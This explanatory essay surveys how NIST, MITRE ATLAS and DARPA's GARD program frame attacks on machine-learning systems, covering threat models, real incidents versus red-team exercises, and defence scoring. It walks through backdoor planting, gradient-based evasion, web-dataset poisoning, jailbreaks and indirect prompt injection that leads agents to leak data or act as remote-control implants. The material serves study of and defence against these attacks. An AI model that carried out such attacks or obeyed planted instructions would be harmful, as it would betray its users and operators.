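# How governments and standards bodies treat adversarial machine learning as a real threat

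## What is adversarial machine learning, and what does NIST assume an attacker can do?

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that exploit how a machine-learning model learns from data and responds to inputs, and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training a spam filter, for instance, means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it sorts a collection of labelled emails correctly. Its owner then deploys it on new mail. An attacker can interfere with the examples during training or with the inputs afterwards. The field predates the current wave of AI. Researchers were defeating simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to defeat neural networks.

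In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, for instance, and a sign classifier misread them. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, to change what the model does later. One team wrote "spam" emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to flag legitimate messages. A privacy attack uses a model to recover its training data or details of the model itself. Given the opening words of a passage about a real person, for example, a language model may complete it with a phone number from its training data. Prompt injection uses text to override a language model's instructions, either typed by the user (direct) or planted in material the model reads (indirect).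 In an indirect attack, someone might send an email telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward certain messages to the attacker's inbox. All of these examples appear in Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a US government taxonomy of the field.

None of these attackers needs a stolen password or a bug in the operating system. The sticker sits in front of the camera, the email arrives like any other, and the computer runs the software its owner installed. Breaking into the machine that hosts a model is a different kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity, though they note that many AI systems are vulnerable to both. The two can overlap, since an intruder who breaks into a server to swap the model file is using ordinary hacking to carry out a poisoning attack.

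Five public-interest bodies have shaped the official view of the subject. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes the taxonomy just mentioned, NIST AI 100-2. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attack techniques and case studies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the GARD program on defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote a set of machine-learning security principles. The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), jointly issued guidelines for developers of AI systems. NIST's taxonomy is the natural place to start because it supplies the vocabulary for describing the attackers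 that the other bodies consider.

### What the attacker wants and controls

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. NIST builds separate threat models for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

Three goals apply to both. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system, for instance through inputs that make the model run unusually slowly. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, as the stickers on the road sign do. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model (security specialists would usually say "confidentiality"). For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions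 on a system's outputs. An example is a jailbreak, a prompt that makes a chatbot answer a question it would normally refuse.

They then list six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI. Three appear on both lists.

| Capability | In predictive AI | In generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or modify some of the training samples | The same |
| Model control | Change the parameters, by planting a hidden trigger or by sending malicious updates to a jointly trained model | Change the parameters, through a public fine-tuning service or openly released weights |
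| Query access | Send inputs and see labels or confidence scores | Send prompts and see outputs, sometimes with control over the generation settings |
| Testing data control | Alter the inputs that the deployed model receives | Not on the list |
| Source code control | Modify the learning algorithm or a software library it uses | Not on the list |
| Label limit | Poison samples without being able to choose their labels | Not on the list |
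| Resource control | Not on the list | Modify documents or web pages that the model will read while in use |

Unlike the other entries, the label limit restricts the attacker, and it is on the list because it makes poisoning more realistic. Anyone can submit a file to a shared malware-scanning platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside method will determine whether the file is labeled "malicious" or "harmless" in the training set. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label".

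Who has model control also differs between the two columns. For a predictive system, it is probably an insider, a corrupt supplier or a participant in joint training. For a generative model with openly released weights, anyone who downloads the weights controls their own copy. They can retrain it until it stops refusing requests, which enables misuse without affecting the copies other people run.

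### A backdoor and a prompt injection, step by step

A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally except when its input contains a particular trigger. BadNets first demonstrated this in 2017, on image classifiers. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing, so the classifier learns to associate the patch with that class. It still labels images without the patch correctly, so a routine accuracy test may reveal nothing, but it assigns images with the patch to the attacker's chosen class.

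In NIST's terms, the attacker needs training data control to insert the doctored images, and testing data control to put the patch on an input once the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require both. The simplest version also requires control of the labels. Clean-label backdoors don't, but they usually need more poisoned samples. If a company outsources its training, whoever does the work could instead plant the backdoor through control of the source code. The trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings one group used against facial recognition.

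Indirect prompt injection requires much less of the attacker. A language model receives its instructions and data together as one stretch of text. When an application fetches a web page for the model to summarise, it puts the page's text alongside the developer's instructions and the user's question, and nothing reliably marks that text as data rather than instructions. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

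The attacker only needs resource control, meaning control of something the model will read. The attacker needs no account on the system, has no conversation with the model and may know nothing about its parameters. The victim is often the person using the application. If the application can also send email or open web addresses, the planted text can make it leak private data, for example by opening an address that belongs to the attacker and has the data written into it. Researchers have hidden such text in parts of a page that human readers do not see. They have also split it across two pages, with an instruction on the first that sends the model to the second for the rest.

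### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and the settings used in training. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may have only query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data.

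Full knowledge turns evasion into a problem in calculus. In one early formulation, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that moves an input *x* into a chosen class *c*:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *c*,

where *f* is the model and ‖*δ*‖₂ measures the size of the change. With access to the parameters, the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, and follow it. The Fast Gradient Sign Method does this in a single step. Projected Gradient Descent takes many steps, and after each one pulls the altered image back within a permitted distance of the original.

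Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on "very strong assumptions", but study them because a defence should be tested against the worst case, including an attacker who knows the defence is there. They call black-box attacks the most practical because these use the interfaces that a system already offers to ordinary customers. They base this judgement on the access an attack requires, not on a count of observed attacks.

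An attacker without access to the model's gradient has to estimate it or use a method that doesn't need it. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to the input and see which way the scores move. If it returns only a label, the attacker can test inputs near the boundary where the label changes. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that with full knowledge of it, and try the resulting inputs on the real target. This often works, apparently because different models learn overlapping boundaries. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, since prompts developed on an openly available language model can also work on a closed one.

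An attacker can also move between the levels. Model extraction, a privacy attack that uses queries to recover details of a model, is often a first step towards a stronger attack. Exact recovery is impossible according to work that NIST cites, and even building a functionally equivalent copy in general takes too much computation to be practical. But researchers have extracted one layer of commercial language models (up to symmetries) through queries alone.

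### What the attack costs

Of the four parts of a threat model, NIST pays the least attention to the attacker's resources. It does note that recent black-box evasion techniques succeed with a fairly small number of queries, "typically less than 1000", a figure for which Vassilev and colleagues cite a single paper on a method called Bayesian optimisation. A thousand queries is very little against an automated online service, but a great deal if each attempt means walking past a camera or if the operator locks accounts after repeated failures. The figure is therefore best read as a sign that not knowing the model's inner workings is no great obstacle.

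The other remark is that an attacker with limited financial resources could poison training data by controlling a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Publishers of very large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave users to download the contents. When domains on the list expire, an attacker can buy some of them and replace the contents. The previous edition of the taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), reports that poisoning 0.001% of an uncurated web-scale dataset, or ten thousand items in a billion, can be enough to cause targeted failures. If publishers also supply a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, downloaders can check that nothing has changed, although the 2024 edition warns that this may not scale to some of the largest datasets.

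This is slightly at odds with a statement elsewhere in the 2025 edition that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. Both can be true, because how hard poisoning is depends mostly on where the victim's data comes from. Buying an expired domain is cheap, but getting into a bank's private fraud data is presumably difficult.

### How the taxonomy has changed

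NIST released the first public draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in March 2023, which is presumably why the edition published in January 2024 is numbered e2023. The next edition, e2025, came out in March 2025. NIST named two main changes: a restructured section on generative AI and a new index of attacks. A comparison of the two editions shows several others, some of which change what counts as an attack.

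In 2024, the fourth goal was "abuse", which covered anyone repurposing a generative system for their own ends, such as producing hate speech or malicious code. In 2025, it was replaced by the narrower "misuse enablement", which means getting past a technical restriction, whatever the restriction is for. NIST explains that the techniques for doing so are much the same across different kinds of harm. Some of what counted as abuse moved to other categories. For example, an email that makes an AI assistant send copies of that email to everyone in the address book was reclassified from an abuse violation to an integrity attack.

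The 2025 edition distinguishes AML from ordinary hacking more sharply than the 2024 edition did. Vassilev and colleagues opened the 2024 supply-chain section with deserialisation, a flaw in several common file formats for saved models that lets a malicious file run code on the computer that opens it. The 2025 edition drops the discussion of this conventional software vulnerability and concentrates there on poisoned data and poisoned models, including research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and safety training. Its list of attacker capabilities for generative AI also replaces source code control with model control.

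NIST's coverage of agents grew the most between 2024 and 2025. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output with tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back into the next prompt. In 2024 NIST included agents in a list of common practices. In 2025 it gave them their own section and warned that an attacker who hijacks an agent may be able to run arbitrary code or steal data from the agent's environment. It also described security research on agents as still in its early stages.

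The 2024 authors came from NIST, Northeastern University and the company Robust Intelligence. The 2025 authors also included Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies set up to study advanced AI.

NIST said in March 2025 that it planned to update the report every year, but the next version did not appear until 9 November 2026. It is a draft with a new number, SP 2400-102, and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST's catalogue lists it under Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, though it has five authors, all of whom worked on the 2025 edition. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, for which it has a new index, and replaces "AI" with "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". Apart from that substitution, the abstract is almost word for word the same as the old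 one, and the draft keeps the scheme of goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 text is still the latest finished edition.

### What NIST leaves open, and why it doubts defences

The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It does not recommend how much risk to accept, which Vassilev and colleagues consider too dependent on the application. It describes what an attack requires but does not rank attackers by likelihood, so a teenager and an intelligence service with the same query access are classified the same way. The 2024 edition placed estimating likelihoods outside its scope. The 2025 edition adds short passages on real-world attacks.

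NIST takes a firmer position on defences, and it is pessimistic. Widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind that exist in cryptography, though many deployed cryptographic systems themselves rest on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be. Without such proofs, most defences are empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may show that they don't.

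Two researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a later team circumvented thirteen published defences by designing an attack for each. Detection is not an easier alternative, because recognising an adversarial example is about as hard as classifying it correctly.

Some protections have held up better, and some come with proofs, though these cover only particular attacks under particular conditions. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, makes models more resistant but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely answer across many noisy copies of an input, and has a proof that holds only for changes below a certain size. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, gives a guarantee against membership inference (working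 out whether a record was in the training set) but not against model extraction.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Because the result does not establish how hard such a prompt is to find, they still see value in testing before release, which can make an attack take more effort than many attackers will put in. They also advise designing applications on the assumption that prompt injection will sometimes succeed, for instance by limiting what a model can do after it has read untrusted material.

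Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Nextgov/FCW that "the number and power of attacks are greater than the available mitigation techniques" (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025). In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model in which defenders continuously monitor and update their systems (NIST, 2026).

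## What evidence do NIST and MITRE have that such attacks happen?

In the summary of NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions" and that their sophistication and impact keep increasing. They give their evidence in two short passages. They begin the one on evasion by conceding that many such attacks have been shown only in research settings, and the one on poisoning by conceding that it is hard to mount.

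In the introduction, Vassilev and colleagues list "well-known cases" in which altered images sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes, made stop signs register as speed limit signs, and caused face recognition to misidentify people wearing glasses "in high-security settings". The glasses and road-sign cases were research experiments, and the best-known lane case was a demonstration, though anyone reading quickly would take all three for accidents or crimes. As Vassilev and colleagues explain some pages later, one research team printed the glasses frames to fool face recognition, and another put the stickers on road signs. In the lane demonstration, in 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab stuck small markers on a road surface, and a Tesla on Autopilot steered into the oncoming lane.

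### NIST's cases from outside the laboratory

The first evasion case comes from ID.me, a company whose face-recognition service verified identities for several US state workforce agencies. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People wore masks, showed the camera pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes (synthetic video of a real person) to claim unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how many attempts succeeded or how many used deepfakes. According to federal prosecutors, one man in New Jersey wore various wigs and got ID.me to verify fake driver's licences as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

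NIST summarises a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are websites that imitate a bank or an email provider to steal passwords. The detector combines several models that each analyse a different aspect of the page's image, and it passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 of these cases, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which criminals had made by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image. None of the criminals had used the optimisation methods that most of the research literature covers.

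The samples came only from pages the detector could not classify confidently, so the analysts never saw pages that evaded it completely or pages it caught outright. Those two figures therefore can't be turned into a success rate. The study does establish that people with money at stake were altering inputs to get past a deployed model, using tools found in any photo editor.

In all three poisoning cases, the system kept learning from the public after release, so attackers needed only public access to influence it. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay updated itself from conversations with Twitter users, and the company took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails in several large campaigns to retrain Gmail's spam filter to let later malicious mail through. On VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, someone uploaded many similar but not identical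 samples from one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified.

These cases offer little support for the claim that attacks are growing steadily more sophisticated. The dated ones run from 2016 to 2022, and the most recent involved the use of wigs. Vassilev and colleagues do describe cleverer attacks on security products, drawn from MITRE's ATLAS, including a universal method for getting malware past a detector made by Cylance. But researchers carried out those attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues say they did not lead to attacks in the wild.

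### How MITRE grades the evidence

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. It follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of intruder behavior in ordinary computer networks, which is organized into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Most of ATLAS's tactics come from ATT&CK, but two are specific to AI, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. AI Model Access covers access from querying a public service to holding the model's weights, and AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or planting a backdoor.

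An ATLAS case study breaks a single attack into steps and matches each step to a technique. Outsiders can propose case studies, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new submission process meant to make this easier. MITRE labels a case an "incident" if the attack was real and an "exercise" if it was carried out by researchers or a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it. Among the copied records in PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, for instance, a December 2022 compromise of the machine-learning library PyTorch is an incident, while a 2019 project by Brown University researchers aimed at OpenAI's GPT-2 is an exercise.

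MITRE (2023) says openly in a fact sheet that ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Others tend to drop this distinction. CyberDefenders, for example, calls the case studies "real attacks on real systems", although its guide opens with a Microsoft red team attacking a Microsoft model.

In September 2025 MITRE went further and began to grade the techniques themselves. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define "technique maturity" as the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

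- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The ATLAS grades improve on NIST's phrase "demonstrated under real-world conditions", which could cover both a test with a sticker on a test track and an actual fraud. Visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter the matrix by grade.

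MITRE grades individual techniques, though, and a technique may be one small step in a longer attack. In version 5.1.0 of the data for its *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, from November 2025, MITRE grades two such steps as "realized": active scanning, which includes looking for open ports on a victim's network, and collecting publicly available models and data. Intruders do both, but neither makes a model misbehave, so a count of realized techniques would mix attacks on models with a good deal of ordinary hacking. Reading a target's technical blog to learn how it uses AI is graded only "feasible", although real attackers presumably do it. The grade reflects the strongest evidence MITRE has on file, so a low grade is weak evidence that nobody uses the technique.

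MITRE's headline totals do not divide the techniques by grade or the case studies into incidents and exercises. The September 2025 release notes give 66 techniques and 33 case studies. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in version 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has since reached version 2026.07.

ATLAS had 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) launched the website. It gained 20 over the next four years and then 24 in the eight months to May 2026. Attacks may have become more common, but the effort to document them has also grown. Cunningham and Dotter say a partnership with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped produce more than 20 new case studies, and MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

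### What the attackers needed

Proofpoint sells a system that scores incoming email and stops what looks malicious. Researchers noticed that it wrote the scores into the message headers. They collected enough scored emails to train a substitute model, then used what they learned from it to write emails that the real system rated as harmless. The attack required some skill in machine learning but no access to Proofpoint's model.

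PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, which reproduces MITRE's record, describes a red team that set out to disrupt a Microsoft Azure cloud service. The team logged in with a valid account, found the model file and the necessary training data, and copied them out by conventional means. They could then craft adversarial examples offline, as white-box attackers. Afterward they used an exposed interface to the live model, first to check that the examples worked and then to carry out the attack. So an attacker can sometimes meet the very strong assumptions behind white-box attacks by stealing a file. However, an intruder with that much access often has simpler ways to do damage.

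The camera-hijack case is an incident in which fraudsters attacked a face-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority. MITRE's fact sheet puts the losses at over $77 million. The fraudsters bought photographs of other people's faces, animated them so that they seemed to blink, and used phones with altered software to feed the video to the verification system in place of a live camera picture. They didn't need to know anything about the model, only to control the device that took the picture, which the system's designers had evidently trusted.

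For AI agents, the most prominent ATLAS material of 2026 concerns OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on people's own devices, is reached through ordinary chat applications, and can act without waiting for approval. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says that MITRE analysed OpenClaw "incidents". At least one of them was not an incident by MITRE's own definition, because its record, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, is labelled an "exercise". In that exercise, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet and was able to reach credentials through them without having to fool a model.

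In another case, which is closer to adversarial machine learning, a single injected instruction makes the model use its tools without approval, and the agent can then serve as a lasting remote-control implant for the attacker (MITRE, 2026). The investigation produced seven new techniques. According to a passage quoted by the security company Adversa AI, MITRE considered all seven fairly mature because each had been "either demonstrated or realized elsewhere in the wild". This wording combines "demonstrated" and "realized", which MITRE had separated into two grades five months earlier.

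Criminals have also targeted OpenClaw. Trellix, another security company, reports that they used ClawHub, the assistant's add-on registry, to spread a password-stealing program called NovaStealer. They persuaded users to paste a disguised command into their terminal or install a fake companion tool, supposedly to fix a problem. These attacks deceived the user rather than the assistant, but Trellix also lists emails and documents that hijack the agent's instructions among the methods now in use. That would be indirect prompt injection by real attackers.

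### Does a wig count?

Most of the real attackers in these cases did something that a researcher in the field would hardly recognise as adversarial machine learning. Whether their attacks count depends on how broadly the term is defined, and NIST and MITRE define it broadly.

The narrow view is based on the classic adversarial example, in which a slight change leaves an object recognisable to a person but causes the model to misclassify it because of some peculiarity in how the model learned. A wig does not fit this definition, since it might fool a clerk just as well. The New Jersey man's wigs may not even have caused a face-matching error. If his forged licence showed him in the same wig, the software would have correctly matched two pictures of one man, and the error would have been accepting the licence. Similarly, in the tax fraud, the person in the video did resemble the person on file,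 and the system's error was to accept the video as live.

NIST takes the broad view that an attack occurs when someone uses control over a deployed model's input to get a wrong decision, whatever mathematics is involved. Defenders have good reason to take this view, because a trick as simple as cropping an image can still lose a company money. Attackers also have no reason to compute a gradient if blurring a logo works.

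A reasonable test for adversarial machine learning is whether the same trick would have failed against a competent human doing the same job. By that standard, the phishing pages qualify. Their makers were counting on them to fool the detector while still looking genuine to victims, which is close to the original idea of an adversarial example. The poisoning of Gmail and VirusTotal also counts because it exploits how a model learns. The wig, the mask and the photograph held up to a camera are mostly old-fashioned impersonation. Deepfakes are harder to classify because they may deceive both people and software.

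Counting simple tricks as adversarial machine learning adds to the evidence that the threat is real, but it also weakens the case for some of the best-studied defences. Much of the research on defences concerns small, carefully calculated changes, and a guarantee against changes below a certain size does not protect against someone who crops out a third of the picture.

Some ATLAS incidents fall outside even the broad definition. In the ShadowRay case, unknown attackers spent seven months exploiting Ray, software that spreads AI workloads across many machines. One of its interfaces did not check whether a user had permission to run jobs, and security scans missed this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. The attackers stole sensitive information and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues,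 2024) reports an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, which would make the attack far costlier than the tax fraud. But the attack did not depend on the machines being used for AI, so in NIST's terms it is traditional cybersecurity.

MITRE deliberately includes such cases because ATLAS covers threats to AI-enabled systems, not only to models. At a NIST event in September 2025, Christina Liaghati of MITRE gave examples of recent malicious attacks, including some on the hosting of AI systems, which the summary of Liaghati (2025), *MITRE ATLAS*, describes as "not part of the actual model". The wider scope is sensible for a company deciding what to protect, but it means that "realized" doesn't necessarily mean "realized by adversarial machine learning".

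### Why the catalogue cannot give a rate

ATLAS doesn't record how often an attack happens or how many systems or decisions were exposed to it, and both numbers are needed to say how common the attack is. Each entry describes one case, so a campaign with tens of thousands of attempts can get a single entry, the same as an afternoon's work by a red team. Even a perfect count of incidents and exercises would show what MITRE's contributors had written up, but little about how often attacks happen.

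The catalogue probably misses many attacks. A successful evasion leaves a log entry that looks like any other correct decision, so the victim may never notice. Victims who do notice may record it as fraud or spam without mentioning a model, and a bank has little to gain from announcing that its verification system can be fooled. Poisoning may be even harder to notice, since its effect may appear months after the tampering.

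On the other hand, researchers want to publish and security companies want customers, so novel attacks on AI systems get attention out of proportion to their frequency. Trend Micro, for example, publicised its own submission to ATLAS as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack" against a model in the cloud, in an article that also advertised the skill of its research team. That does not make the finding wrong, but there is no comparable incentive to report that an AI system ran for a year without being attacked, or to write up another routine attack such as someone using a wig to fool an identity check.

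ATT&CK has the same problem, even though it draws on far more reports than ATLAS. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* pooled 22 public sources of statistics on how often attackers use each technique. A third of the techniques did not appear in any of them during the period studied. Attackers may have had no use for those techniques, or nobody may have been looking for them, and the data cannot show which.

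MITRE would reply that ATLAS exists to help people prepare, and that one well-described case can be enough for that. A red team testing a spam filter benefits from knowing exactly how the Proofpoint researchers proceeded, whether or not a criminal ever copied them. By the same reasoning, defenders who waited for a criminal to use a technique before treating it as a threat would be unprepared for the first attack.

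MITRE has also tried to get more victims to report attacks. In September 2024 it launched AI Incident Sharing, which lets trusted contributors submit and receive anonymised data on real incidents. They can record which system and users an incident affected, what they know about the attacker and how they detected the attack. Colter and colleagues compare the scheme with two other MITRE programmes: CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, and ASIAS, which collects aviation safety data.

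Anonymity should encourage companies to share cases they would otherwise keep to themselves. However, the comparisons with CVE and aviation somewhat overstate what the scheme can show. CVE lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so its length doesn't measure the number of attacks. The aviation industry can turn incident reports into a rate because it knows how many flights take off, but nobody keeps a similar count of the decisions AI systems make. The sharing scheme also depends on a circle of trusted contributors, so even a complete tally of its reports would describe only the organisations that had joined.

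## What attackers did DARPA's GARD program prepare for?

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019, before MITRE's catalogue of attacks existed and when the case for the program rested mostly on laboratory results. DARPA's launch statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses the familiar example of an altered stop sign. Hava Siegelmann, the first program manager, said that attack methods were "now in their infancy" and that GARD was meant to prevent the chaos that could follow once they matured.

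DARPA's other reason was that the defenders were losing. Attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target and kept getting past new defences, each of which stopped only particular attacks. DARPA's funding announcement, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes adversarial training as promising because it works against any method of computing a small change to the input. But the training was slow, and it protected only against changes that were small by one chosen measure. A bright sticker may not count as small by that measure. DARPA therefore refused to fund work aimed solely at specific attacks. It asked for defences against broad classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a testbed for comparing defences.

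### The attacker in the funding announcement

DARPA listed white-box and black-box attackers, much as NIST later did, and added a "blind" attacker, who knows little about the system and cannot query it. This attacker has to use adversarial examples made for a different model. Researchers had rarely considered this case, but DARPA thought it important because a defence that only hides the model does not stop this attack.

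The attacker could alter a digital image already inside the system or change the physical scene in front of the camera, for example with a sticker, without being able to control the exact input. Bruce Draper, who took over from Siegelmann shortly before work began, told Federal News Network that earlier academic projects had mostly studied something like an insider threat, in which the attacker can change the exact input.

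GARD covered both poisoning and evasion attacks, though each team could choose to work on only one. Every team had to defend systems that process still images, plus sound, video or both. The tasks included classification, locating objects and predicting what would happen next. The program planned to make the attacker stronger over four years.

| Phase | Length | Inputs to the defended system | Additions to the attacks |
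|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | A single source of images, sound or video | Evasion and poisoning attacks from the literature |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of the same kind, such as two cameras | Black-box attacks, more resources, combined attacks and backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds of sensor together, such as sound and video | White-box attacks and still more resources |

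The order suggests that phase 1 attackers would mostly be blind, although DARPA did not say so outright. In phase 3, the defender also gained the ability to respond to a suspected attack, for instance by collecting more data.

DARPA complained that published attacks "often unrealistically assume unbounded resources". It required teams to analyse the time and computing power that their algorithms used, and it planned to consider how many queries or poisoned samples an attack needed. DARPA gave these resources more attention than NIST does in its taxonomy. However, the announcement sets no limit on the attacker's resources in any phase, so it is hard to tell whether DARPA had in mind a hobbyist or a foreign military.

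GARD excluded data theft and privacy attacks, ordinary cybersecurity, and attacks on military or other government systems. It was a basic research program, which may explain why DARPA, a defence agency, left out military systems.

DARPA also barred the teams from inventing new attacks to advance their research. They had to use published attacks, including any that appeared during the program, though the testbed's builders could adapt these to new conditions. In effect, GARD prepared for an attacker who reads the research literature and can modify published attacks. Such an attacker is weaker than the researchers NIST cites, who designed a separate attack for each defence they broke. Nicholas Carlini of Google, who worked on GARD, said in ZDNet's *These experts are racing to protect AI from hackers* that a researcher can do everything as well as possible, publish, and then be proved wrong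 by a better attack.

### How DARPA scored a defence

The scores use four measurements of accuracy. *N* is the model's accuracy without an attack. The other three are its accuracy under attack: *P* with no defence, *B* with a standard defence such as adversarial training, and *M* with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores:

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

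A perfect defence scores 1. The other score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, compares the new defence with the standard one:

(*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

Anything above 1 is an improvement on the standard defence.

Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time, and an attack cuts this to 10%. A standard defence brings accuracy back up to 40%, and a new one to 60%. Then *N* = 0.90, *P* = 0.10, *B* = 0.40 and *M* = 0.60. The new defence has restored 50 of the 80 percentage points lost, for a first score of 0.625. The standard defence restored 30 points, so the second score is 50/30, or about 1.67. DARPA's goals were to exceed the following values:

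| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The example meets both image goals for phase 1 but neither goal for phase 2 or phase 3. To get a first score of 0.95, the classifier would have to be right 86% of the time under attack.

The second phase 3 goal is impossible in this example. A defence that restored all the lost accuracy would score 80/30, or about 2.67, which is still below 3. Unless a defence makes the model more accurate than it was before the attack, it can score above 3 only if the standard defence recovers less than a third of the loss, and above 100 only if the standard defence recovers less than 1%. The targets for sound and video therefore make sense only if existing defences were almost useless. That was probably close to true in 2019, at least for sound,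 where DARPA knew of no published physical attacks or defences.

Both scores also depend on the attack the evaluators choose. If they use an off-the-shelf attack that was not designed to beat the new defence, *M* will be higher than it would be against a determined opponent. DARPA warned of a similar problem, in which a weak attack paired with a weak defence could make a related measure, *N* − *M*, look better than it should. It also planned to look at computing time and energy use, since a defence could reach its target and still take too much time or energy to run.

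### Tools without a final score

In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's main tools. Armory is a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that IBM developed before GARD began and GARD then expanded. ART also includes privacy attacks, which GARD did not study. Draper said ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory was for those who test them.

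The release also included APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and MITRE supplied further datasets and scenarios. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding flaws. DARPA said developers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

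No published evaluation shows whether any team met the phase 3 goals. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no scores. The theoretical work also seems to have been unfinished. Draper said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems*, recorded the year before GARD ended, that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go".

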